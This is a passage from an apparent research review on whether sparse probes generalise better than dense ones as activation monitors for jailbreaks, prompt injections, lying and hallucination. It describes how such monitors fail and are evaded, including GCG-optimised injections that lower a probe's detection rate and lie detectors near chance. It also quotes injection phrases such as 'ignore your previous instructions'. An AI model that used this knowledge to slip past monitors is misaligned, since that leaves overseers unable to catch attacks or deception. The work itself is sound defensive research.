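| Compact signal | 101 | 99.96% | 75% | 2% |

When the shortcut is compact, the dense probe's accuracy barely falls, because the shortcut is a tenth of its evidence. The single-input probe relies entirely on the shortcut, so its accuracy falls to chance. When the signal is compact, the single-input probe is unaffected, but the dense probe has added up 100 weak shortcuts that together outweigh the signal. If all of them reverse, the dense probe misclassifies almost every input.

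Accuracy on the training sources rises with the number of inputs in both cases, so a developer can't use it to work out which case they are in.

The two cases also differ in how much evidence the shortcuts provide in total, which makes the dense probe's collapse look more typical than it may be. Suppose instead that the compact input has mean 3.0y, so that A and B are both 9. If the shortcuts stop predicting the label, the dense probe gets 98% whichever side is compact. The single-input probe gets 99.9% if it reads the signal and 50% if it reads the shortcut. The dense probe is the safer bet here, since it gives up about two percentage points at worst against a possible loss of half the accuracy. (If the shortcuts reverse, though, the dense probe falls to 50% as well.)

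The compact-signal case closely resembles a model in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues, 2018). In the model, one strong input agrees with the label y 95% of the time, and d weak inputs each have mean ηy and variance 1. Averaging the weak inputs gives more than 99% accuracy once η reaches 3/√d, which is 0.3 for 100 inputs. An adversary who can shift every input by 2η can change each weak input's mean from ηy to −ηy, and the accuracy of the average then drops below 1%.

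More data doesn't fix this. Tsipras and colleagues proved that a standard linear classifier trained with unlimited data still gets over 99% on ordinary examples and under 1% on the shifted ones, because the weak inputs are the best guide to the label until someone shifts them. They also trained ordinary classifiers on real images of handwritten digits, using only the pixels that correlated relatively well with the label. These classifiers were robust without any special training, and adding more pixels improved accuracy but reduced robustness. This experiment is probably the best support in this literature for the idea behind sparse monitors.

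It isn't clear how much of this applies to prompts. The adversary in the model can change each input separately, but someone writing a jailbreak can only change the text and may not be able to reverse 100 activations at once. The weak inputs in the model are also independent, whereas real activations are correlated. If each pair of the 100 weak inputs has a correlation of just 0.1 within each class, their average identifies the label 82% of the time instead of 99.9%, because averaging doesn't remove the noise they share. This correlation makes the dense probe rely less on weak shortcuts, but it also makes the probe less able to combine a signal spread across many weak inputs.

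### The coordinates decide what is compact

Turning the axes, which made a dense probe sparse in the toy model, can also reverse which of the two cases suits the sparse probe. Take the 100 weak inputs x₁ to x₁₀₀ and rotate their axes so that the first new coordinate is

u = (x₁ + x₂ + … + x₁₀₀)/10

The new coordinate u has mean 3.0y and variance 1, and the other 99 new coordinates have mean zero in both classes. All the evidence from the weak inputs is now in u, which becomes the best single input in both cases in the table.

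The dense probe is rotationally invariant, so it gets exactly the same results in the new coordinates as in the old ones. The sparse probe now reads only u, and its results depend on what the weak inputs carried. If they carried the signal, it gets 99.9% accuracy whatever the shortcut does, slightly better than the dense probe, whereas in the old coordinates it was guessing once the shortcut stopped working. If the weak inputs were shortcuts, it gets 99.9% on the training sources, 50% when the shortcuts stop predicting the label, and 0.1% when they reverse, although in the old coordinates it was more robust than the dense probe.

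So the hypothesis that sparse monitors generalise better assumes that they read coordinates in which the signal takes up only a few and the shortcuts take up many. SAE latents are the most natural candidates for such coordinates. But researchers train SAEs without labels, so the training doesn't distinguish concepts that matter for harm from concepts that only accompany it.

In theory, SAE-like methods could also beat any linear probe, dense or sparse. Barin-Pacela, Joshi and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Probing, Start Coding*, point out that when a model represents more concepts than it has activations, a rule that is linear in the concepts need not be linear in the activations. They estimate that recovering a million concepts, with 100 active at once, takes about 920 activations with a nonlinear method but about 20,000 with a linear one. A typical residual stream has around 4,096 activations,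 which is enough for the nonlinear method but not the linear one.

A linear probe should do worst on new combinations of concepts. In one of their examples, the label depends only on concept 1, which appears in training only together with concept 2. A probe can do well in training by responding to concept 2, but it then fails when concept 1 appears with concept 3. An attack monitor would have the same problem if every harmful request in its training data used role-play and a later one used a spreadsheet instead.

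They tested this on synthetic data, where they knew the true concepts. A method that solves for the active concepts separately on each input, given the correct list of concept directions, reached about 97% accuracy on new combinations. When it had to learn the directions itself, it beat a linear probe (92% to 83%) with up to 500 concepts but fell behind with more. SAE latents gave no consistent advantage over the raw activations at any size. So finding the right concepts can help in principle, but current SAEs don't seem to find them.

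### Why sparse probes on SAE latents might fail

Smith and colleagues expected harmful intent to be a fairly simple combination of a few concepts. Some would be parts of the harm itself, such as danger or violence, and others would be phrases typical of people trying to cause harm. If each concept had its own latent or small group of latents, a sparse probe could select those latents and exclude the shortcuts. But their sparse SAE probes transferred to new jailbreaks less well than dense probes did, and they proposed several explanations.

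One possibility is that harmful intent isn't a simple function of a few concepts. Then even a perfect SAE, with one latent for each concept the model uses, would leave the signal spread over many latents, as in the compact-shortcut case. Smith and colleagues consider this a fundamental problem for SAEs, because harmful intent is the sort of concept people want to detect. They also suggest a milder version, in which the concept is fuzzy and depends on the judgement of whoever wrote the labelling rules, but then it is surprising that dense probes generalised so well.

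Another explanation is that the concept is simple but the SAE hasn't learned its parts properly. Some directions may be missing, so the probe has to approximate them with other latents, or a latent may mix the concept with something else. Synthetic experiments by Barin-Pacela and colleagues support this. The directions their SAEs learned were substantially wrong, and replacing the encoder with a better method of finding the active concepts didn't help when the directions were kept the same.

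Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, found something similar when they compared trained SAEs with versions whose feature directions or activation patterns were random. The random versions scored 0.69 on sparse probing and the trained ones 0.72. A sparse probe's good performance on familiar data is therefore weak evidence that its latents correspond to real concepts. In the paper's tests on synthetic data, where the true features were known, three of the four SAE designs recovered only 7–9% of those features, despite explaining about 71% of the variance in the data.

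A latent that mixes signal and shortcut can harm a sparse probe more than a dense one. *Understanding the Failure Modes of Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (2020) describes data with two inputs, one containing the clean signal and the other the signal plus a shortcut. A classifier that maximises the gap between the classes puts weight on both, although the clean input would be enough. For example, suppose the signal is 1 on attacks and −1 on harmless prompts, and the shortcut is 0.5 and −0.5 in training. On attacks, the mixed input is then 1.5 and the clean input is 1, so a sparse probe that keeps only the input with the largest difference between classes keeps the mixed one. If the shortcut becomes −1.2 on a new attack, the mixed input falls to −0.2 and the sparse probe misses the attack. A dense probe that maximises the gap gives the clean and mixed inputs weights in the ratio 1 to 1.5,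 so it scores 1 + 1.5 × (−0.2) = 0.7 and still detects the attack.

The remaining explanation is that an SAE can also have latents for shortcuts, which makes the shortcuts compact in the sense of the worked cases. While checking their data, Smith and colleagues noticed that one of the latents that best separated harmful from harmless prompts seemed to respond to question marks. The harmless dataset contained questions, while the harmful examples were all instructions. A 1-sparse probe on that latent would have done very well in training but failed against an attack phrased as a question.

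Smith and colleagues guess that a mixture of these explanations is correct. If SAEs miss or blur concepts, better SAEs could help. If the problem is that some latents represent shortcuts, a developer could look at the latents a sparse probe uses and delete the suspicious ones, which is much harder with thousands of dense weights. Smith and colleagues had in effect already tried this when they used the latents to find formatting differences and removed those differences from the data, but the dense probe can't learn those shortcuts from the cleaned data either.

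## Controlled comparisons on ordinary concepts and on lying

A direct way to test the hypothesis is to train a sparse probe and a dense probe on the same labelled prompts from the same model, then test both on data from a different source. Several teams have done this for concepts such as whether a question can be answered or whether a model is lying, but none of these experiments used jailbreaks or prompt injections.

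These experiments are limited as evidence about attacks. A researcher who translates a test set into French hasn't picked French because it defeats the probe, whereas an attacker keeps whatever works. Attacks are also more varied than most of these concepts, so a handful of features may cover them less well. We can't use the experiments to estimate how many new attacks a monitor would miss, but we can use them to check whether sparse probes usually generalise better when the data change, which we'd expect if reading fewer inputs prevents overfitting in general.

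### 113 classification tasks

Kantamneni and colleagues collected 113 yes-or-no tasks, such as deciding whether a headline ran on a newspaper's front page or whether one sentence follows logically from another. Their probes read the last token at one layer of Gemma-2-9B, and they repeated the main experiments on Llama-3.1-8B. They fitted each sparse probe with an L1 penalty on the 16 or 128 SAE latents whose means differed most between the two classes. The dense baselines were logistic regression with an L2 penalty and four other standard methods, including boosted decision trees and a small neural network.

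The researchers tested whether a developer who already had the five dense methods would gain anything from adding SAE probes. For each task, they picked the method with the highest AUROC on validation data and recorded its AUROC on separate test data, once with SAE probes among the candidates and once without. Reporting the best SAE probe on the test data would have been misleading, because the best of many probes scores well partly by luck.

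With balanced classes and up to 1,024 training examples, an SAE probe came first on the validation data in 14 of the 113 tasks. Yet including SAE probes slightly lowered the average test AUROC. This didn't surprise the researchers, since a dense probe has little trouble when data are plentiful. They then made training harder in three ways that might favour a sparse probe:

- They cut the number of training examples, to as few as two.
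- They varied the share of positive examples from 5% to 95%.
- They flipped up to half of the training labels at random.

SAE probes did not meaningfully improve average performance in any setting. In the flipped-label setting, the validation data also had wrong labels, so the researchers compared one 128-latent probe directly with dense logistic regression.

The result for scarce data fits the hypothesis poorly, because Ng's theorem suggests that a sparse method should do well when there are few examples and a few inputs carry most of the signal. Perhaps a few SAE latents usually don't carry most of it, or perhaps the classes are far enough apart that a dense probe doesn't need many examples. Among SAE probes, those that read fewer latents also had lower AUROC on familiar data.

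Every method read the same layer, chosen because the dense methods did best there. This may have put the 16-latent probe at a disadvantage, because it can't combine many weak signals as a dense probe can, and a concept spread over many latents at that layer might take up only a few at another. Letting each method use its own best layer would be fairer, although the difference might be small.

Sparse probes did have one notable success, which was finding existing label errors in a dataset of grammatical and ungrammatical sentences. One latent seemed to respond to ungrammatical text. Its activations conflicted with many of the labels, and in those cases the label was often wrong. When the researchers asked three language models to judge 1,000 of the sentences, the majority verdict contradicted 25% of the labels.

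They then trained classifiers on the original labels and tested them on sentences whose labels the language models rejected. The classifier that used only this latent did best, followed by a 128-latent probe, with dense logistic regression well behind. The dense probe may have done worst because it has more freedom to fit wrong labels. But all three had about the same overall accuracy on the corrected labels, so the single latent must have made more mistakes on the sentences whose labels were not rejected.

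### When the test data change

For eight of the tasks, Kantamneni and colleagues trained probes on the ordinary data and tested them on 300 examples of a different kind. They changed the language of the text in three tasks, and in another three they altered how names were written or replaced historical figures with cartoon characters. The last two used existing harder versions of a grammar test and a logic test. Dense logistic regression did better overall than the SAE probe, and Smith and colleagues at DeepMind got a similar result with jailbreaks.

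The researchers thought the SAE probes might have used either latents for shortcuts or latents for the right concept that stopped working on the new data. To test whether shortcuts were the cause, they took three tasks where the SAE probe had done badly and selected the top eight latents for each task. Claude 3.5 Sonnet described each latent, and OpenAI's o1 ranked the descriptions by relevance, with instructions to put likely shortcuts last. If shortcuts were the problem, a probe restricted to the most relevant latents should do better on the shifted data.

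Using one latent instead of eight raised AUROC by 0.024 on spotting the phrase "living room" and by 0.052 on the logic task. On the third task, deciding whether a historical figure was a politician, the paper reports an increase of 0.077 but concludes that the task needs all eight latents, which only makes sense if AUROC fell. The two clear gains were much smaller than the drop between familiar and shifted data, so shortcuts don't seem to be the main problem.

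The "living room" task supports the second explanation. Its most relevant latent, which Claude described as responding to mentions of living rooms, had an AUROC of 0.99 on the original English sentences and 0.64 on French ones. The researchers suspected that it responded only to the English phrase, so they had GPT-4o translate "living room" into 15 languages. The latent was most active on the English version and inactive on the French one.

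The latent detects the right thing, but only in English, so deleting suspicious latents can't fix this. In the worked cases with compact signals and compact shortcuts, the signal was equally strong in training and testing and only the shortcuts changed, but here the signal disappears in French. A probe that spreads its weight over many inputs has some protection, since some of them may still work in French, whereas a probe on one latent has none. An attack monitor could have the same problem if it relied on a latent for the English phrase "ignore your previous instructions".

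### How much of the difference comes from pooling?

Bricken and colleagues at Anthropic reported in 2024 that SAE probes slightly outperformed dense ones. Kantamneni and colleagues suspected that this had to do with how the probes combined information across tokens. The SAE probes took each latent's maximum over all the tokens. The dense probes did the same with each residual-stream coordinate, which works poorly because those coordinates have no particular meaning.

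To check this, Kantamneni's team ran SAE probes with maximum pooling on 60 of their tasks. SAE probes that read only the last token had beaten the dense methods 2.2% of the time. With maximum pooling, they beat dense probes that still read only the last token 19.6% of the time. The researchers then added dense attention probes and selected between pooled and last-token versions for both SAE and dense probes. The SAE probes now won 8.7% of the time. More than half of their earlier wins with pooling had therefore come from comparing probes that read the whole prompt with probes that read only its last token.

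Tillman and Mossing (2025), in *Investigating Task-Specific Prompts and Sparse Autoencoders for Activation Monitoring*, got better results for SAE probes. They used activations from a version of GPT-4o, made by their employer, OpenAI, and an SAE with about 512,000 latents. Their tasks included detecting harassment and violence in 2,610 expert-labelled passages, which is closer to misuse monitoring than most of Kantamneni's tasks. The SAE probes used max pooling and normally read the 1,000 latents that best separated the classes, but ten latents gave competitive results on harassment when training data were plentiful.

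On familiar data, these probes generally beat dense probes that read the last token. The exception was judging whether film reviews were positive, where these probes did worse with little training data. Pooling is again the likely reason, since SAE probes that read only the last token did better on this task. The last token's activations may already contain much of the information about a review's sentiment, so the other tokens would mostly add noise.

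Tillman and Mossing then tested the harassment and violence probes on two shifts, from English to other languages and between single messages and longer conversations. In two of the four cases, SAE probes did worse on the new data than dense probes with the same score on familiar data. The losses seem to have come mainly from the change of language, as with the "living room" latent. The methods performed more alike when the conversation format changed.

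This comparison holds the score on familiar data fixed, but a developer needs to know which probe scores higher on new data. Suppose a dense probe scores 0.85 on English and 0.80 on other languages, while an SAE probe scores 0.90 and 0.81. The SAE probe's score drops more, but it's still higher on both. So a probe can "generalise worse" in this study without catching less on new data. The two kinds of probe also pooled tokens differently, and the study had no dense attention probe, so it doesn't isolate the effect of using fewer features.

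The researchers had more success with prompted probes. They added a question after the passage, such as whether it contained violence, and ran a dense probe on the last token before the model's answer. On new data, this matched or outperformed the ordinary dense probe in all four cases. It was also the most reliable method with few training examples. Presumably the question makes the model gather the relevant information from the whole passage into that last token. Prompting takes extra computation because the model has to process the passage again with the question attached. Combining prompts with SAE latents gave no substantial further gain.

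### Can the model answer this question?

Translating a test set changes its wording but not the concept being tested. In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Generalize?*, Heindrich, Torr and colleagues (2025) studied whether a question is answerable, a concept that takes quite different forms in different settings. They trained probes on passages from SQuAD, a reading-comprehension dataset, paired with questions that the passage did or did not answer. They then tested the probes on four other datasets. One contained equations, some with an undefined variable. Another contained questions about the age of either a celebrity or someone the model would not know.

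Each sparse probe used a single latent, chosen from 131,072 at one layer of an instruction-tuned Gemma 2 model. On SQuAD, the best latents were about 80% accurate and the dense linear probes about 90%. A gap like this is expected, because a dense probe can fit thousands of weights to the training data, while a sparse probe can adjust only a scale and a cut-off.

On the other datasets, neither kind of probe was reliably better. At layer 31, several latents and the dense probe did well on the equations, and a few latents matched the dense probe on another set of passages with questions. All of the leading latents did badly on yes-or-no questions. But some of them, each used alone, carried over well to the celebrity questions, where the dense probe did badly despite reading thousands of activations.

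This would be more useful if a developer could tell which latent to choose. In this experiment, the three latents that did best on SQuAD also transferred best, but more generally this held only for the top one. At layer 20, the researchers found latents that worked well on the yes-or-no questions, the equations and the celebrities, but training on SQuAD had not selected them. They conclude that the usual selection method can fail even when good latents exist. However, a good latent is easier to find when one can look at the target data, and with 131,072 to choose from, a few will look good by chance.

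Heindrich and colleagues also tested reading several latents together. This improved accuracy on SQuAD, but on new data the groups were no better than the best single latent, and sometimes worse. The result fits the idea that extra inputs mostly help with the training sources. It doesn't show that one latent is the right number, because a developer can't identify the best single latent without examples of the new data.

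The training data mattered more than the number of latents. When the researchers trained the probes on the yes-or-no questions instead of SQuAD, results on the other datasets could get considerably worse for both kinds of probe. The unanswerable yes-or-no questions were made by pairing questions with passages from similar examples, so the training data contained only one kind of unanswerable question. Training an attack monitor on a single family of jailbreaks limits it in a similar way.

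### Lying

Lying is closer to what safety monitors look for, and dense probes have had some success in detecting it. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues at Apollo Research (2025) trained linear probes to detect strategic deception. According to Tillman and Mossing, these probes performed strongly and often beat methods that see only the model's text. In one version, the researchers asked the model whether its last response was deceptive, filled in the answer "No", and read the activations at that point. This probe separated deceptive responses from control responses almost perfectly.

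In *Beyond Liars' Bench*, Moustafa, Feser and Mai (2026) compared probes on dense activations with probes on SAE latents, using a harder test. They trained the probes on 1,000 examples from DolusChat, a dataset of fabrications, omissions and exaggerations, and tested them on four kinds of lie from a separate benchmark. Both kinds of probe used activations from layer 31 of Gemma-2-27B. The table gives AUROC for logistic regression. The last column gives a rough ceiling from a dense probe trained on half of each test set and tested on the other half, using activations taken after a follow-up question.

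| What the model lies about | Dense | SAE | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Itself, to convince the user of something false | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.92 |
| Knowing the user's gender, which it must keep secret | 0.51 | 0.46 | 0.77 |
| Answers to multiple-choice questions on hazardous topics | 0.48 | 0.48 | 0.61 |
| Knowing how to do something hazardous | 0.35 | 0.31 | 0.79 |

The SAE probe never did better than the dense one, but both were close to chance on most of the lies. The differences are too small to mean much, especially since the researchers ran no significance tests. They also tried five other kinds of probe and suggest that SAE latents may help with lies on hazardous topics. But the AUROC gains there were only 0.01, and every kind of probe did worse with SAE latents on the last row of the table.

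The ceiling shows that the model's activations contain information about these lies, but training on DolusChat doesn't teach a probe to use it. An AUROC of 0.35 means the probe tends to score lies *lower* than honest answers. On Mistral-Small-3.1-24B, a dense probe scored 0.13 or 0.14 on the same kind of lie, depending on the layer. Moustafa and colleagues think making something up and falsely denying hazardous knowledge may look like opposites along the direction the probe learned. A sparse probe would do no better if its latents had the same problem.

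The follow-up question that worked so well for Apollo did not help much here, where dense monitors had AUROCs between 0.43 and 0.58. A method's measured performance can therefore range from nearly perfect to nearly useless depending on the kind of deception.

This experiment provides less evidence about sparse monitors than the comparison suggests, because the researchers describe passing the activations through an SAE before fitting the probe, but not selecting a small number of latents. It mainly tests whether probes work better on SAE latents than on the model's own activations, as Fomin's probe on all the latents does for attacks.

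### Are the autoencoders to blame?

Almost all of these sparse probes read SAE latents. If the latents don't correspond to real concepts, the poor results may be due to the SAEs rather than to reading few features. Korznikov and colleagues provide some evidence for this with their partly random SAEs. In one version, they fixed each latent's direction at random. In another, they fixed the encoder's weights at random and trained only the decoder and each latent's activation threshold.

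They then tested how well the best single latent could identify concepts such as the language of a text or the topic of a news story. For one SAE design, with 225 latents active per token, the fully trained SAE and the version with random directions were both 70% accurate. The version with a random encoder reached 65%, where guessing gives 50%. The researchers point out that among tens of thousands of latents, some will match almost any concept by chance. For the same reason, the good latents that Heindrich's team found by searching the target data may be chance matches. These accuracies were measured on familiar data, so they don't show whether trained latents transfer better than random ones.

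Better SAEs might help, but progress has been slow. Kantamneni and colleagues compared eight designs released between October 2023 and December 2024 and found that probes performed slightly better with newer designs, but the trend wasn't statistically significant.

In *Improving Robustness in Sparse Autoencoders via Masked Regularization*, Narayanaswamy, Thopalli and colleagues (2026) changed the training data instead. They were concerned about feature absorption, where a latent for a general concept stops responding to some cases because a more specific latent now covers them. For instance, a latent for words starting with S might cover only the short ones. During training, absorption lets the SAE use fewer active latents when two features often occur together. To break up these co-occurrences, they replaced 30% of the tokens at random with "..." before running the text through the language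 model and training the SAE on the activations.

On Kantamneni's eight shifted datasets, masking raised the SAE probes' mean AUROC by 1.48% for Pythia-160M and 2.4% for Gemma-2-2B. Dense probes on the raw activations still did better for both models. For Gemma, the same SAEs did slightly worse on a standard sparse-probing test without a shift (74.2 against 74.5), so the gain on shifted data probably isn't just from the probes being better in general. The SAEs had only 4,096 latents, with about 20 active per token. Kantamneni's team got its best results from SAEs with many more active latents, and masking may not help those as much.

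Delisle and Tan (2026), in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, identified a different flaw. In many models, a few coordinates take enormous values at certain tokens, so a single direction can account for up to 99.9% of the variance in the activations. An SAE has to reproduce this direction accurately, but many combinations of latents can do this, and each training run finds a different one. They ranked the latents of GPT-2 SAEs by how much removing each one harmed the model's predictions. On average, 47 of the top 50 had no match in another SAE trained on the same data.

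They fixed this by removing the dominant direction before training the SAE and adding it back afterwards. In the affected models, the share of the top 50 latents that reappeared in another run rose from 4–39.5% to 73–99.5%. Using these more reproducible latents in probes changed average accuracy by less than one percentage point for every model, across four text-classification datasets with 20 latents per probe. Changes on single datasets ranged from a loss of 2.44 points to a gain of 3.13.

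This flaw is unlikely to explain the earlier results. Gemma-2-9B, the main model in Kantamneni's experiments, was the least affected of the ten that Delisle and Tan studied, and 92% of its top 50 latents reappeared without the fix. The publicly released SAEs that Kantamneni's and Heindrich's teams used for Gemma 2 also showed little sign of the problem. Latents are also chosen for a probe because they separate two classes, and these need not be the latents whose removal does the most damage.

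### Choosing features by what they do

Another reply is that the latents may be fine and the problem is how researchers choose them. A difference of class means picks out features that correlate with the label in the training data, which can include shortcuts. Researchers could instead choose features that the model uses to produce its behaviour, which they can test by changing the features and watching the output.

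In *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors*, Huang, Tao and colleagues (2025) tested this idea on predicting whether a model's answer is correct. In one of their five tasks, the model had to say whether an item's price lay between two bounds. The researchers started from a hypothesis about the steps the model goes through, such as comparing the price with each bound. They then searched for a small set of directions in the activations that holds the result of a step. To test the directions, they copied the values along them from one prompt into another. If the directions are right, the model's answer should change as the hypothesis predicts.

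The team used these directions to predict correctness in two ways. The first, counterfactual simulation, copies the values from a new prompt into several familiar prompts and checks whether the model then gives the same answer as it did on the new prompt. If it does, the model is probably solving the new prompt in its usual way. The second, value probing, is more like an ordinary activation monitor. It reads only the values along the directions and measures how clearly they fall on one side of a learned boundary.

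To shift the data, the researchers changed details that shouldn't matter, such as replacing the dollar sign with a lira sign, or changed the inputs themselves, such as the language of people's names. Both causal methods beat probes on features chosen regardless of their causal role. Counterfactual simulation did best, with an average AUROC 13.84% higher than that of earlier methods.

This is some of the better evidence that restricting what a monitor reads can help with new data. But the monitor is restricted to directions that can each put weight on every activation, rather than to a few neurons or SAE latents. The method is therefore sparse only in coordinates that the researchers learned for the task, like the turned axes in the toy model. Counterfactual simulation also requires running the model repeatedly for each prompt, which removes much of the compute advantage of an activation monitor.

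The method is also harder to apply to attacks. Huang and colleagues worked on tasks where earlier research had already identified at least part of the mechanism. Nobody has a comparable account of how a model recognises every kind of attack. A developer could look for the directions that cause the model to refuse harmful requests, but a successful jailbreak may work by suppressing those directions, so a monitor that read only them could miss it.

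## Experiments with a few neurons, attention heads or tokens

If sparse probes have done badly because of flaws in SAEs, a monitor could avoid those flaws by reading a few of the model's own neurons or attention heads. Several teams have built such monitors, some of which detect their targets almost perfectly from a handful of numbers. But most of the tests used new examples of familiar kinds of failure, and only one team compared a monitor that reads a few activations with dense probes.

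### Detecting tool-use mistakes

Ke and colleagues built PRISMS to detect three mistakes that language models make with external tools such as search engines and databases: needless calls, where none of the available tools is suitable; missed calls, where the model needed a tool and didn't use it; and calls with wrong arguments. They studied six models from the Qwen3, Llama and Gemma families. For needless and missed calls, the probe reads the last token of the prompt, before the model has written anything. For wrong arguments, it averages over the tokens of the call.

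The researchers kept the 3–5% of MLP neurons that added most to the residual stream, then fitted an L1 probe on them. They separately searched for the smallest number of neurons that would be enough.

| Mistake | AUROC in the six models | Neurons these probes used | Fewest neurons needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missed calls | 0.895–1.000 | 10–110 | 1–2 |
| Needless calls | 0.908–0.996 | 21–107 | 2–16 |
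| Wrong arguments | 0.856–0.895 | 255–742 | about 128 |

The AUROCs are for the larger probes, not the ones with the fewest neurons. The task was also easier for needless and missed calls because the researchers ran each prompt eight times and dropped those where the model made the mistake only some of the time, leaving the probes only clear cases to separate.

The number of neurons a probe needs depends on where it reads as well as on what it detects. When Qwen3-1.7B reasoned before acting, a probe for needless calls needed 38 neurons at the end of the reasoning. As the researchers moved the reading point back to earlier tokens, the number grew to 714 and detection got somewhat worse. Perhaps the signal becomes concentrated in a few neurons only once the model has made its decision.

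The sparse probes beat dense ones in three comparisons on Qwen3-4B. For needless calls, the sparse probe had an AUROC of 0.994 and the dense probe 0.978. On When2Tool, a separate benchmark of whether a prompt needs a tool, a probe with 151 neurons scored 0.934 and a dense probe with 94,720 inputs scored 0.880. For wrong arguments, the sparse probe scored 0.886 and two dense methods scored 0.869 and 0.856.

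The When2Tool result looks like overfitting. Both probes had only 900 training prompts, and the dense one had an AUROC of 0.9998 on those. Ng's theorem favours an L1 penalty in this situation. However, Ke and colleagues ran this dense probe with its published settings, whereas they usually tune the sparse probe's penalty on validation data. A stronger L2 penalty might have narrowed the gap.

The advantage on wrong arguments is less convincing. The calls came from three datasets, and Qwen3-4B got the arguments wrong in 10% of the calls from one, 37% from another and 49% from the third. A probe can therefore do fairly well on the combined data by recognising which dataset a call came from. When each dataset was scored separately, the sparse probe beat one of the dense methods on the first dataset (0.905 to 0.869) but lost to it on the other two (0.817 to 0.863 and 0.823 to 0.846).

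### Random neurons work almost as well

Ke and colleagues also replaced their selected neurons with the same number of random ones in each layer. This lowered AUROC by at most 0.011 in their main setting, which used the top 3% of neurons on failures and the top 3% on correct responses.

Much smaller random sets also worked. This matters because the sets above contained thousands of neurons, and the L1 probe might have succeeded only by using the labels to find some good ones among them. In Qwen3-4B, 45 random neurons detected needless calls with an average AUROC of 0.989 over ten draws, compared with 0.996 for 45 selected neurons. The gap was larger for wrong arguments, where 41 random neurons scored 0.748 and 41 selected neurons scored 0.780.

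The likely explanation is that the signal is redundant, with many neurons each carrying some of it. If a neuron's average activation differs by half a standard deviation between the two classes, its AUROC is only 0.64. But adding up 45 such neurons with independent noise raises the difference to 3.4 standard deviations and the AUROC to 0.99. Real neurons share some of their noise, so each would have to separate the classes somewhat better to reach the same AUROC.

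Redundancy also makes the choice of neurons unstable. When the researchers changed only the random seed of the fitting algorithm, 12% of the 100 most heavily weighted neurons stayed the same for needless calls, 36% for missed calls and 61% for wrong arguments. Two probes can therefore perform about equally well on familiar data while reading mostly different neurons.

The selected neurons did help change the model's behaviour. With no tool available, Qwen3-4B tried to call one 53% of the time. Adding a direction built from the selected neurons to its activations reduced this to 11%, whereas a direction built from random neurons raised it to 58%. So neurons can be useful for controlling a behaviour without being especially good for detecting it.

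The main tests used new prompts but the same kinds of mistake. In a transfer experiment in the appendices, the researchers took a direction for suppressing needless calls from their own data and applied it to When2Tool. It reduced needless calls by 18.5 percentage points more than a random direction did. This tested how well the intervention transfers, but not how well the monitor does, because the When2Tool probe was trained on When2Tool's own prompts.

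### Prompt injections and attention heads

Prompt injections are closer to the attacks that monitors are meant to catch. BASIS, the system by Qin and colleagues, detects them from where the model's attention goes. For each attention head, it computes

ρ = S_ins / (S_ins + S_data)

where S_ins is the attention that the last token of the prompt gives to the developer's instructions, and S_data is the attention it gives to untrusted text such as a document. A value near 1 means the head attends mostly to the instructions. The application has to know which tokens are which.

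BASIS has two sparse probes on these ratios. The existence probe estimates whether the untrusted text contains an injection. The breach probe, trained only on attacks, estimates whether the model will obey it. BASIS rejects a prompt only if both scores are high, because rejecting a prompt whose injection the model would have ignored stops the model from doing the user's task. When Qwen3-8B had only basic instructions and classified the sentiment of text, 322 of 500 attacks failed without any defence. BASIS rejected 12.4% of these, while the other detectors rejected 89–100%. The successful attacks that BASIS let through made up 1.6% of the 500.

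For Qwen3-8B, the existence probe typically used about 10 heads and the breach probe 100–300. As the researchers increased the penalty, the existence probe used fewer heads but kept an AUROC of 1.000 until the penalty removed every useful head, when its AUROC dropped to chance. The breach probe got gradually worse. A very sparse monitor can therefore be enough to detect an injection but lose information about whether it will work.

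Qin and colleagues also tested whether the existence probe works on types of injection it wasn't trained on. They used six types, including a plain request added to the text, an order to ignore previous instructions, a false claim that the task was complete and a fake message from an administrator. They trained a probe on each type and tested it on all six, using Qwen3-8B with four combinations of task and instructions, and every AUROC was 1.000.

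But the six types are similar. Each tells the model to output an exact string from the same list and ends with the same sentence telling it to output nothing else. A probe could detect all six by responding to that demand, and might miss an injection that asks the model to forward an email. An earlier attention-based detector, Attention Tracker, also had an average AUROC of 1.000 on every model in the main detection test, so the data may be too easy to separate good detectors from better ones. The transfer experiment also didn't test a dense probe, which might have scored 1.000 too, so it doesn't show whether sparsity helped.

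The probes transferred less well when the researchers measured log-loss, which penalises confident errors and badly calibrated scores. Those trained on one type of injection typically had a loss of 0.15–0.27 on the others, compared with 0.03–0.04 for a probe trained on all six. So a threshold set on one type may not suit another.

In a harder test, an attacker could see the probe scores and optimise the injections against them. One method, GCG, searches for a string of tokens that makes the attack work. When GCG also optimised the string to lower the breach probe's score, the share of successful attacks that BASIS caught fell from 94% to 73%. When GCG and a second method targeted the existence probe instead, BASIS still caught all 99 successful attacks.

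This is encouraging for a probe that reads so few heads, but the experiment covered only one model, one task and one set of instructions, and it included no attack on a dense existence probe for comparison. The existence probe's task is also easier, since an injection that works presumably has to draw some of the model's attention.

### Hallucination neurons

In *H-Neurons*, Gao, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested sparse probes on several new datasets to detect hallucinations, which are plausible but false statements, in six models. They fitted an L1 probe to the contributions of each model's neurons while it answered trivia questions from the TriviaQA dataset. The probes kept between 1 and 35 of every 100,000 neurons. In Llama-3.1-8B, the probe kept about nine out of 460,000.

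They then tested the probes on three other sets of questions without retraining. The table compares the probes' accuracy, averaged over the six models, with that of probes trained on the same number of random neurons.

| Questions | Selected neurons | Range over models | Random neurons |
|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 78.8% | 70.1–83.6% | 62.4% |
| Natural Questions (general knowledge) | 68.8% | 63.3–71.5% | 57.2% |
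| BioASQ (biomedicine) | 71.4% | 66.0–75.5% | 58.3% |
| Questions about things that don't exist | 80.9% | 43.1–96.7% | 62.3% |

The selected neurons carry over to other datasets to some extent. Their average lead over random neurons shrank from 16 percentage points on TriviaQA to 12 on Natural Questions and 13 on BioASQ, so a modest part of the lead was probably specific to TriviaQA. Results on the invented entities varied widely. The probe for Llama-3.3-70B was 96.7% accurate, but the one for Llama-3.1-8B reached only 43.1%, worse than the 50.6% from random neurons. This contradicts the paper's claim that the selected neurons did better for every model and setting.

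Random neurons did much worse here than in the tool-use experiments, so not every signal is as redundant as the tool-use one. But random neurons are a weak baseline, and beating them doesn't show that sparsity helps a probe generalise. A dense probe trained on the same TriviaQA answers might have lost either more or less accuracy on biomedical questions.

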